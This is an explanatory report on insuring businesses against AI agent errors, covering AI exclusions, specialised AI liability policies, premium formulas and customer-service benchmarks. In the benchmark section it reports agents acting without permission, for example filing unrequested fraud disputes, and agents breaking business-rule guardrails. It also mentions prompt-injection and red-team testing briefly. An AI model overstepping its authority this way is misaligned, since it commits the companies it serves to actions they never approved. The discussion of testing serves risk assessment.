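The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". Nearly any agent built on a language model would meet this definition. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later injury, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim.

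CG 40 47 makes almost no difference to the copier discount, because it removes cover for harms that the discount didn't cause. A seller worried only about discounts would need to check a different policy. The exclusion would matter for the fire, and also if the agent falsely told a customer that a rival's copiers were stolen, since general liability normally covers defamation.

It is unclear how many policies contain these forms. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use them, or their own equivalents, by April 2026. The title relies on a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. That count does not establish that thousands of policies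 contain the exclusion, because one insurer can file in dozens of states and a filing in force only allows the insurer to use it.

According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, The Information found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers for general liability policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. But an insurer can still add an approved exclusion at the next renewal, possibly with little warning.

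In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses. That is plausible for a business whose main danger is an AI system that could injure people, but less convincing for a shop with a sales chatbot, because the shop's general liability risk is still mostly people tripping and getting hurt.

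Competition may slow the spread of the exclusions, because customers can move to an insurer that doesn't use them. Some British insurers are moving towards affirmative coverage, where the policy names AI losses and specifies when the insurer will pay for them, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### W.R. Berkley's broader exclusion

W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, has written an exclusion that matters much more for mistaken commitments. Berkley intends it for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary liability policies (which cover people who manage employee benefit plans). It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

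The ISO forms exclude three kinds of harm when generative AI causes them. Berkley's exclusion covers all AI, regardless of the type of harm. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* notes that Berkley's exclusion applies to use by "any person or entity" and expressly includes communications created with AI. An agent's quote to a copier buyer is such a communication.

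This exclusion would remove the seller's best chance of an insurance payout. An errors and omissions policy might otherwise pay the $150 that a customer lost because of a false rebate, but the exclusion lets the insurer refuse without arguing about contracts or prices. The exclusion also applies to a company's policies and procedures for AI, according to Insurance Journal, so directors sued for poor oversight of the agent could lose their cover too.

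Taken literally, the exclusion might apply to an accountant's mistake just because the accountant used AI to tidy up a letter. A court might read it more narrowly, especially if the literal reading left a policy covering almost nothing. But in July 2026 Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal there had been no leading case on how to interpret AI exclusions. She thought the first lawsuits might well involve errors and omissions or directors' and officers' policies.

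A company can also lose cover even if its policy has no clause labelled as an AI exclusion. Fenwick warns that insurers may change definitions, narrow exceptions or add questions to the application form. According to Ropes & Gray, some insurers make cover conditional on the company disclosing its use of AI and how it manages that use. If the seller's application described a chatbot that answers questions, and the seller later let it grant discounts, the insurer might dispute a claim for that reason alone.

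### What to ask the broker in writing

A broker's assurance over the phone is little help in a dispute. ISO's common conditions say that policy terms can be "amended or waived only by endorsement issued by us", meaning the insurer. The seller should ask the broker which clause supports each answer and, where the wording is unclear, get an endorsement from the insurer. The seller should do this well before renewal, to leave time to approach other insurers.

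1. Our agent sells 5,000 copiers at $400 below the intended price. Which policy pays, and how much, if we honour the orders? What if we refuse and the customers sue?
2. Would we pay one $25,000 deductible for those orders, or one for each customer?
3. Does our errors and omissions policy treat quoting and selling our own goods as an insured service, including when software does it without human review?
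4. Which exclusions for contracts, guarantees, prices, refunds and discounts apply? Will the insurer make an exception for commitments outside limits that we had set in advance?
5. Does our cyber policy pay if our own agent causes the loss with valid credentials and there is no attacker?
6. Does our crime policy pay if a fraudster deceives our agent and not an employee?
7. What wording about AI has the insurer added at the last two renewals, and which exclusions has it filed but not yet used?
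8. Is there a sublimit for AI losses, do legal costs use it up, and can we buy more?
9. What have we told the insurer about what our agent can do, and which changes must we report before the next renewal?

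## Choosing an insurance policy written for AI errors

The office-equipment seller's ordinary policies probably won't cover a mistaken discount, so the seller might look for affirmative coverage, which names AI losses. Insurers sell this as an addition to an existing policy, a stand-alone liability policy, or a performance guarantee. Each pays out for a different event, and a company can easily buy a policy with "AI" in its name that doesn't cover the mistakes its agent is most likely to make.

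### Additions to an existing policy

Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, describe policy additions that restore cover for AI under specific conditions after an exclusion removes it. HSB, a US insurer in the Munich Re group, announced such an addition for small and medium-sized companies in March 2026. HSB sells it only through partner insurers, which add it to their own policies, subject to regulators' approval, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

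IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* lists three kinds of claim that the addition covers: bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. ISO's broadest generative AI exclusion removes the same three from general liability policies. The addition would therefore pay for a fire caused by the agent's unsafe wiring advice, but probably not for the copier discount, which the general liability policy never covered.

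AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies covers contaminated training data, use of material without permission, and breaches of AI regulation. It applies mainly to companies that develop their own generative models, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' body. A seller that bought its agent from a vendor may therefore not be covered.

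An addition can also have a very low sublimit. A Lockton broker gave the example of a $5 million technology policy that pays at most $25,000 for AI liabilities, in a Financial Times article republished by Armilla AI as *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). That sublimit is about 1% of the seller's $2 million repeated error.

### Stand-alone liability policies

A stand-alone policy is a separate contract that covers outsiders' claims over the company's AI. Testudo sells one on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Before the policy launched, Big I listed five kinds of claim it would cover, including an outsider's financial loss from errors or misstatements in AI output. A customer who passed up a rival's $3,850 copier because the agent described a false rebate has suffered that kind of loss. But the policy does not cover the seller's own loss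 from honouring a mistaken price.

When Armilla's policy launched in 2025, it paid for a mistake only if the insurer also judged that the AI had performed worse than initially expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose rate of correct answers had fallen from 95% to 85%. It said the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had underperformed in this way. If the chatbot had always been wrong 5% of the time, and its answer to Jake Moffatt was one of those errors, Air Canada would have had to cover the loss itself.

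That condition may no longer apply. Armilla AI (2026) now describes an "all risks" policy that covers claims from an agent's "incorrect decisions, improper tool use, or escalation errors", and lists these separately from losses caused by measurable underperformance. A buyer should check whether the policy wording still requires a fall in accuracy.

### Performance guarantees

A performance guarantee pays when a measured error rate passes an agreed threshold. Munich Re has sold this kind of cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. Munich Re first examines how the client built the model and what could go wrong, then uses past performance to estimate how often the model will fail, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The parties also have to agree on what counts as an error and how to measure it.

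In one version, the AI vendor buys insurance to back a promise to its customers. Barker, for example, values luxury goods that borrowers offer as collateral and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong; Munich Re insures that promise. A vendor of AI sales agents could similarly promise that no more than 1% of quotes will be wrong. In the other version, the company that uses the AI insures its own losses. Munich Re's *aiSelf* does this for both self-built and purchased AI. It does not require the company to be legally liable, so no customer has to sue. It is therefore the only one of the three forms that naturally fits a seller that honours its agent's mistaken commitments.

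Munich Re's aiSure is only partly parametric, although AgentInsured, an online market guide, calls it a parametric product. Such a product pays when a measurement passes a trigger, without the usual investigation of the claim. In Munich Re's own example of a fraud detector that misses a fraud, the payout equals the loss incurred, so a client should still expect to show what the errors cost.

### The same errors under each form

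Suppose the seller's agent takes 20,000 orders a year, and the seller can buy a guarantee that covers its own losses once more than 5% of orders have the wrong price. The table compares that guarantee with an add-on like HSB's and a stand-alone policy like Testudo's.

| Error | Addition to general liability | Stand-alone liability | Performance guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 separate discounts, honoured ($40,000) | No | No, because nobody claims | No, because only 0.5% of orders are wrong |
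| Those 100, plus one discount repeated in 5,000 orders, all honoured ($2.04 million) | No | No, because nobody claims | Yes, because 25.5% of orders are wrong |
| A false rebate that costs 5,000 customers $150 each, and they claim ($750,000) | No | Yes | Only if false statements count as errors |
| Wiring advice that starts a fire | Yes | Yes | No, because it is a single error |

The guarantee looks best for the repeated error, but small changes in its wording could make it worthless. If it measures errors as a share of all customer conversations, and the agent has 200,000 a year, the same 5,100 mistakes give an error rate of 2.55%. The seller would still have lost $2 million but would receive nothing. The seller should ask for a rate based on orders and measured over a short period, such as a week, so that a sudden failure isn't averaged out by months of good performance.

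The definition of an error matters just as much. If the seller's price file was wrong and the agent quoted it correctly, the insurer could argue that the AI made no mistake. These terms are negotiable, at least in principle. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that sells aiSure cover to AI vendors, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold "is defined individually for each risk".

### The products compared

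"Ask" in the table marks a detail that a buyer should get from the insurer in writing.

| Product | Who can buy it | Errors it names | First-party loss or liability | Maximum limit | Who carries the risk | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC | Vendors and users of AI agents | Invented policies, misquoted tax information, data leaks | Liability | Ask | Ask | July 2025 |
| Armilla | AI companies and businesses that use AI | Inaccurate output, declining accuracy, agents' wrong decisions | Liability | $25 million | Lloyd's insurers, led by Chaucer at launch | January 2026 |
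| Testudo | US companies that use other firms' AI | Errors and misstatements in output | Liability | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | January 2026 |
| HSB | Small and medium-sized companies, through partner insurers | AI use that causes injury, property damage or advertising injury | Liability | Ask | Ask | March 2026 |
| AXA XL | Cyber customers that build their own generative AI | Contaminated data, use of material without permission, regulatory breaches | Both | Ask | AXA XL | 2024 |
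| aiSure through Mosaic | AI developers and vendors | A missed accuracy target | Vendor's losses under its guarantee | 15 million euros or dollars | Mosaic, with Munich Re | February 2026 |
| Munich Re's aiSelf | Companies that use AI in their own business | Underperformance and declining accuracy | First-party | Ask | Munich Re | Ask |
| Cowbell | US small and medium-sized companies | Acting outside its authority or without approval, inaccurate output | Both | Ask | Ask | On sale from January 2027 |

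Exclusions are the hardest detail to find. The public descriptions of Armilla's, Testudo's and Cowbell's policies list no exclusions, only what is covered, but the policies will certainly have some. Jia and colleagues report that AXA XL excludes intentional and grossly negligent acts. A buyer should ask each insurer for the full wording before comparing prices, and look first for the contract, price and discount exclusions that bar claims under ordinary errors and omissions policies.

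Armilla's and Testudo's liability policies seem the most plausible for the office-equipment seller. Armilla's first liability policy was for US companies but covered claims worldwide (Insurance Journal, 2025). Testudo has raised its limit from $8.5 million (Insurance Insider US, *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*) to $9.25 million (Atrium). Testudo's policy suits a seller that bought its agent from a vendor. A seller that built its own might not qualify, because before the launch Testudo planned to turn away developers that adapt a foundation model for a particular application.

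QBE is one of the insurers behind Testudo, although its own cyber policy wording would cap payouts for LLMjacking. These positions are largely consistent, because an insurer that covers AI risk in a separate policy can charge for that risk and choose its customers, whereas under an ordinary cyber policy it may have to pay for AI losses it hasn't priced.

The broker Founder Shield comes closest to naming mistaken commitments. Its marketing for generative AI liability insurance lists chatbots "making unauthorized promises" among the uses it covers. A broker's marketing does not bind the insurer, so the seller should ask which policy clause supports that description.

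Other products are harder to assess. AgentInsured reports that Counterpart added AI cover to its professional liability policies in November 2025. This would mainly help firms that sell services such as accounting or consulting. CFC expanded its cyber policy in October 2026, but the main addition reported in Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) is personal protection for senior executives, which would not help a company whose agent misquoted a price.

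Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million in funding. Its software checks each of an agent's decisions against the company's rules and blocks those that break them, and Harbor says it insures the remaining risk. Combining the two would suit the repeated error well. But Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) names no insurer, limit or policy terms, so a buyer should treat Harbor as a supplier of controls until it provides a policy the buyer can read.

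### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes software that runs more than three million voice agents for other businesses. On 11 February, it announced that it had become the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1, AIUC's certification standard for AI agents (ElevenLabs, 2026).

To earn the certificate, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitated real failures, such as made-up answers and prompt injection, in which someone slips the agent instructions that override its own. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents are robust, but doesn't say how many the agents failed.

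Even if the agents passed all 5,835 tests, their true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000 (at 95% confidence), assuming the tests were a random sample of real conversations. At that rate, an agent that took 20,000 orders would get about ten wrong. The tests were not a random sample, though. They were harder than ordinary conversations, which makes the estimate too pessimistic, but they could not include errors in a particular customer's price list.

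ElevenLabs says a company can now insure against errors such as an agent "providing incorrect information to a customer". Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* adds that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The announcement attributes the cover to unnamed "leading insurers" and omits the limit, deductible, premium and exclusions.

It is also unclear whether each customer gets its own policy limit. If thousands of customers share one, a single fault in ElevenLabs' software could use it up. Customers can apply for their own AIUC-1 certificate, and ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer, whose agent answers questions about properties, finished the process in four weeks. The remaining work matters for mistaken commitments because the customer decides which prices the agent is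 given and what it may offer.

Ordinary insurance rarely pays when a human salesperson gives too large a discount, so sellers have less reason to be reassured than it sounds when ElevenLabs says that companies can now insure agents "just like any other employee".

AIUC has gone further in describing what its insurance might cover. Its examples in Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) include an AI assistant in finance that makes up a policy, much as Air Canada's chatbot did.

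A record of paid claims would be better evidence than any of these examples. Armilla's comment on Air Canada and Munich Re's illustrations of fraud detection and car inspections all concern hypothetical cases. Neither ElevenLabs nor Cowbell mentions a payment in its announcement. A buyer can reasonably ask an insurer whether it has ever paid a claim over a wrong price or promise, and what evidence the customer had to provide.

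### Who wants this insurance

The best evidence on demand is a survey the Geneva Association commissioned in February 2025. It covered 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

These figures probably overstate demand. Every respondent's organisation already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, so the survey left out the businesses least likely to be interested. Respondents could also say yes without paying anything. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said they would pay 10% more.

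More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms also believed their current insurance covered generative AI risks, which is a little odd given how many would pay extra for such cover. Some may have been right, but many had probably never checked their policy wording.

The survey asked about broad risks, such as liability to customers and suppliers and cybersecurity, which ranked first, so it can't show how many companies want insurance for mistaken prices. But it found that firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance more, while frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand. The office-equipment seller is also more concerned with insuring against severe mistakes than against frequent minor ones.

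A 10% increase may not buy much. If the seller spends $50,000 a year on insurance, it would offer an extra $5,000, while the repeated error costs it an average of $100,000 a year. Forecasts of the market are also imprecise. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted $500 billion by 2030, while a Deloitte forecast cited by Jia and colleagues puts AI insurance at $4.7 billion by 2032. Kvist's company sells this insurance, and the lower figure is much easier to believe.

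### A test for any policy

Before buying a policy, the seller should ask whether it would cover losses from a valid but unwanted deal made by an agent that had permission and worked as designed.

Suppose the seller lets its agent give 10% off to customers who seem likely to buy elsewhere. The agent classifies almost every customer that way and sells 5,000 copiers at $3,600 each. It never exceeds the permitted discount, nothing malfunctions, and each sale is a binding contract. The seller honours them all and earns $2 million less than it expected.

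Cowbell's new policy is a good test case because its trigger is unusually broad. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes an "AI Incident" as including cases where an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval, fails to operate within established controls, or produces inaccurate output. The copier agent did none of the first three. The seller could call the quotes inaccurate, but customers paid the $3,600 that the agent quoted.

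Even if Cowbell accepted that there had been an incident, the seller would still need a part of the policy that pays for this loss. The closest part covers "unrecovered funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions, or control failures". That fits $50,000 that an agent sent to a fraudster, but not revenue the seller never received. The policy also covers the cost of correcting or withdrawing inaccurate output, which might help with offers that customers had not yet accepted.

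None of the other policies clearly passes the test either, based on their published descriptions. Testudo covers outsiders' financial losses, but these customers saved money. Armilla covers claims arising from an agent's incorrect decisions, but nobody has made a claim. Munich Re could pay without a claim, but only if the parties had agreed beforehand how to recognise an unnecessary discount. That would mean working out which of the 5,000 customers would have gone elsewhere without the discount.

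Insurers have good reason to be wary of such bargains, so the seller will have more success if it changes what the agent is permitted to do. If the seller caps discounted orders at 500 a month, the other 4,500 in the example are unauthorised, and the seller can use the logs to prove it. An insurer can also test the cap before selling the policy.

The seller could then ask for a clause under which the insurer pays the difference between the price the agent agreed and the lowest price it was authorised to accept, whether or not a customer makes a claim. Once the agent has used up its 500 discounts, its lowest authorised price is the full $4,000. If the cap failed and all 5,000 orders went through at a discount in a month, the insured loss would be 4,500 × $400, or $1.8 million. A policy with a $1 million limit would pay $1 million of that if the orders counted as one claim.

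## Calculating the premium

If the office-equipment seller finds a policy that covers its agent's mistaken discounts, the insurer has to decide what to charge. It starts by estimating how many claims it will pay each year (the frequency) and the average payment per claim (the severity). Multiplying the two gives the expected claims, the average amount the insurer expects to pay out on the policy each year.

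Only the $2 million repeated error adds to expected claims, because each separate error falls below the deductible. If the policy treats the 5,000 orders as one claim, $1,975,000 remains after the deductible, and the insurer pays $1 million of that, which is the policy limit. At a 5% chance each year, expected claims are $50,000 a year.

The premium also has to cover expenses, profit and the risk of a wrong estimate. An insurer can allow for these simply by choosing a target loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims. With a 60% target, the premium is $50,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $83,300. This would be more than the $60,000 the seller pays the vendor for the agent.

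The 60% is an assumption, and real loss ratios vary widely. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quartile paid out an average of 29% of premiums, according to Trout and colleagues. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. A low loss ratio can come from high prices, careful choice of customers or luck, so 29% isn't a sensible target. But the gap shows how badly some insurers can misjudge a risk that changes quickly.

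That is the reason for an uncertainty charge, which can be large. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates a market in which language models play companies choosing between insurance quotes. Its premiums start from expected loss, a charge for unusually bad outcomes, and expenses, and it uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95. Multiplying the seller's expected claims alone by 2.95 would give a premium of $147,500. The multiplier is a simulation setting, so it is weak evidence of what insurers actually charge.

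### A formula for AI agents

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The paper presents the formula as schematic and gives no values for the adjustment factors, so nobody could use it as it stands to quote a price. The table fills in values for the seller, assuming 20,000 orders a year. A factor of 1 means no adjustment.

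| Factor | Meaning | Main source of the input | Seller's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | What the insurer pays per incident | Claims, incident records, adversarial tests | $1 million |
| Probability | Chance of an incident per unit of use | Performance tests, and claims once there are enough | 1 in 400,000 orders |
| Exposure | How much the company uses the agent | Usage data | 20,000 orders a year |
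| System specifications | How the agent works and what safeguards it has | Audits and questionnaires | 1 |
| Sector | How costly mistakes are in this industry | The company's application | 1 |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for causes that hit many customers at once | Models of large shared failures | 1 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium left after claims | The insurer's own choice | 40% |

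The result is again $83,300. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the 40% has to cover them as well as profit.

An insurer can estimate severity from losses that people cause. Bad financial advice should cost about the same whether it comes from a chatbot or an employee. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, helps find the upper end of the range. Testers could spend a week trying to get the largest possible discount from the seller's agent. If they never got more than 10% off a $4,000 copier, $400 would be a reasonable estimate of the most the seller could lose on one copier.

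Performance tests estimate probability by running the agent on the kind of work it will normally do. Unlike claims records, they measure this particular agent in its current form, including its instructions and safeguards.

Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's revenue or size, which Trout and colleagues consider crude. A large company may use an agent only to summarise documents, while a small one may let agents handle every sale. Trout and colleagues would prefer a direct measure, such as the number of requests sent to the model. An insurer could collect this automatically, much as some car insurers record how far and how fast customers drive.

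Usage is the right measure for the 100 separate errors but a poor one for the repeated error. If the seller's orders doubled to 40,000, the formula would double the premium to $166,700. But the repeated error starts when someone loads a wrong price or discount rule, which extra orders don't make more likely. Extra orders would increase the loss from that error, but the insurer's share has already reached the policy limit.

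A better measure for this risk is the number of price updates. Suppose the seller makes 50 a year, 1% of them contain a serious mistake, and one serious mistake in ten goes unnoticed until it has affected 5,000 orders. The chance of a mistake affecting that many orders in a given year is then about 5% (50 × 1% × 10%). The seller can estimate the number of updates and the rate of serious mistakes from its own records. The share that goes unnoticed depends mostly on its controls, which is why insurers offer discounts for good ones.

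The premium includes a sector factor because the same mistake costs more in some industries. An agent that gives financial advice can trigger regulatory action, whereas one that manages a shop's stock probably can't. An office-equipment seller should therefore have a fairly low sector factor.

### What past incidents show

Claims records would be the best evidence of frequency, but measuring a rare event takes many of them. If an insurer covered 100 similar sellers for a year, it would expect one repeated error at a true chance of 1% and five at 5%. After one year with few claims, it could rule out 10% with some confidence but would still know little about whether the chance was 1% or 3%.

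By the time an insurer had more data, its customers would be using different agents. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, and they expect models based on past claims to lag behind. Li, an actuary, adds that agents leave few details of what they did and may behave differently the next time.

Insurers can sometimes price a risk with little data. Nuclear insurers rated incidents accurately by the 1970s despite having very little experience to go on. Trout and colleagues credit this partly to on-site inspections and in-house engineers. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, so an inspection remains useful for longer than a test of an AI agent does.

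The best attempt at a general measure of incident frequency is an analysis by AIUC, the lead author's employer. Its incident index combines four series: public reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Its usage index combines user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models processed, and companies' spending on models.

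From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. To check that no single source drove this result, the analysts recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two series at a time. It fell in 44 of 45 versions.

Trout and colleagues rightly doubt that the indices support strong conclusions. The indices have only three annual data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. Companies rarely publicise failures of their internal systems. The incident index also mixes actual harm with attempted misuse that a company stopped. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures include reports of child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic's also include banned accounts, neither of which relates to wrong prices.

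Individual comparisons vary a lot. Public incidents per dollar of company spending on models fell by 91%. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only comparison in which both figures come from the same company, fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The lawsuit counts also depend on the definition used. The index includes 173 suits over three years, while the report elsewhere cites about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone.

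Claims can also rise while the incident rate falls. By AIUC's figures, usage grew about 19-fold in two years, so total incidents still nearly quadrupled. An insurer that charged a fixed premium while its customers' usage grew that much would lose money even as agents became more reliable.

The evidence on severity consists mostly of increasingly expensive cases. Trout and colleagues contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, blames false statements in Google's AI search results for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They expect some wrongful-death suits over chatbots to settle for millions. These cases suggest that the worst AI losses are growing, but the larger ones involve reputation and injury, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a mistaken discount.

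Public incident databases rarely record dollar amounts. The seller's own figures give a more useful estimate of the possible loss, which is the size of a mistaken discount multiplied by the number of orders the agent could take before anyone noticed.

### Tests of agents that must follow rules

Performance tests could fill part of the gap. The best-known one for customer service is τ-bench (tau-bench). Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in 2024. In the test, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written rules, and uses software tools to look up and change records. According to *CAST* (2026), the original version has 115 retail tasks, including returns and cancellations, and 50 airline tasks, including bookings and refunds.

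The best text-based agents now complete about 85% of the original kinds of task, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. Agents that talk to customers by phone are less reliable because they also mishear names and codes, but Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that their best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

In a harder successor, τ-Banking, the agent must first find the rules, which are spread across 698 documents. An average task needs information from about 19 of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try. Giving agents the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so they often misapplied rules they had been given. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3% in more recent results from *𝜏³-Banking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

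Sierra also found that many models did what the customer asked and then added something "helpful" without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a new card. This failure is worrying for an insurer because such an agent may also offer refunds without permission.

These tests measure consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and succeeds in c of them, its score for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The test averages these scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts at a task scores 75% on pass^1 and 0% on pass^4.

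GPT-5.5's pass^4 on τ-Banking, the chance that it passes a task on all four attempts, was 20.6%. If its 37.4% chance of passing a single attempt were the same for every task, pass^4 would be only about 2%. The much higher actual figure means it gets some tasks right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. An agent that misreads a refund rule for one customer is therefore likely to misread it for the next, so repeated errors are more likely than a single failure rate would suggest.

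AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests office work rather than conversations. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in July has 657 tasks, with guardrails that represent business rules. Every model in the launch results broke some of them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads the current *AutomationBench-AA* results with 79.3%, a score that counts only objectives completed without breaking a rule. If rule-breaking is ignored, it completed 94% of objectives. The difference of about 15 points is work that looked finished but broke a rule.

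The models with the fewest violations are small, older ones, probably because they complete so little. An insurer that based premiums on violation counts alone would charge the least for agents that complete little work.

### Why a test failure rate is not a claim rate

An agent that fails 49% of τ-Banking tasks would mishandle 9,800 of the seller's 20,000 orders if it failed at the same rate. The running example assumes 100 separate errors a year, and the insurer expects to pay one claim every 20 years.

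Part of the difference arises because Sierra designed τ-Banking to be hard, while most people who want a copier ask simpler questions. Some failures also cost an insurer nothing. An agent that wrongly refuses a discount fails the test but doesn't commit the company to anything. Most real errors are also too small to exceed the deductible, and a customer who gets an unexpected discount has no reason to complain.

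The tests can also contain errors. Sierra has corrected tasks in the original τ-bench that listed an incorrect action as the answer, many of them after an audit by Amazon. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of τ-Banking that fixed grading errors affecting agents that had recovered from a problem partway through a task.

These reasons all make the test rate too high, but tests can also miss the errors that matter most. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* says it scores only the resulting data and ignores the agent's reply. Air Canada's chatbot changed no data when it told Jake Moffatt to claim a refund later, so a test like this could not have detected its mistake.

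The τ-bench family does only slightly better. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks from the second version, explains that an agent passes if the database ends in the right state and the customer has heard every required fact. Compliance with the airline's policy has zero weight. An agent could therefore pass while promising something the policy forbids, as long as it never recorded the promise. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) suggests checking what the agent did separately from what it told the customer about the policy. An insurer that covers mistaken commitments should care more about the second check.

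Ordinary tests don't measure the repeated error either. The seller's agent might quote perfectly from the right price file, then repeat a mistake 5,000 times when someone loads the wrong one. Ruling this out by testing would be impractical, because testers would need about 1.2 million orders without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the repeated error starts in fewer than 1 in 400,000 orders.

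Causing the failure deliberately would be cheaper. Testers could load a wrong price into a copy of the system and count how many orders went through before something stopped them. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar method, chaos testing, for systems of several agents. The test would show the insurer how large the loss from a wrong price would be, but not how often someone will load one.

Ordinary tests are still useful for comparisons. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability because the failures it produces, such as wrong information and policy violations, resemble real ones. If a new model breaks refund rules twice as often as the old one on the same tasks, an insurer has good reason to expect more claims, even if it can't say how many.

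### Pricing from the agent's own log

Xu and colleagues would instead have the insurer look at what an agent did. They argue that one price per model makes no sense, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and disastrous in a financial firm. They would insure each episode, which is one customer's agent doing one task, together with its trace (the log of its messages and its use of software tools).

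The expected claim for an episode is:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, v reflects how clearly the log shows that the agent caused it, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the policy limit, and E means the average over possible losses. For the seller's repeated error, with v at 1 and ρ at 0, the formula gives 5% × $1 million, or $50,000. For a separate $400 error, it gives zero because the loss is smaller than the deductible. If poor logs lowered v to 0.8, the expected claim would fall to $40,000, so the insurer would expect to pay less and the seller would have worse cover.

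To estimate p, the method scores each of the agent's actions on how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how easily someone could attribute a loss to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other factors, so reading a file, which has zero irreversibility, always scores zero. The score for the whole episode gives extra weight to the riskiest actions, and a fixed curve converts it into a probability.

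One worked case involves a coding agent that fixes a program for reading dates and then updates a company's live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. The database update raises the estimated chance of a loss from about 6% to 23%, and the final check leaves it at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is:

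1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

The $18,327 is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, which actuaries call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Charging for it nearly doubles the premium.

To compare pricing methods, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes. The simulated customers' average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 for companies that let agents only read documents to $250,000 for financial firms. A single price per product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 for a price based on the customer, task and trace.

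Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then stopped buying, which raised the price for the remaining customers. Insurers call this adverse selection, and it is the most convincing argument for pricing agents individually.

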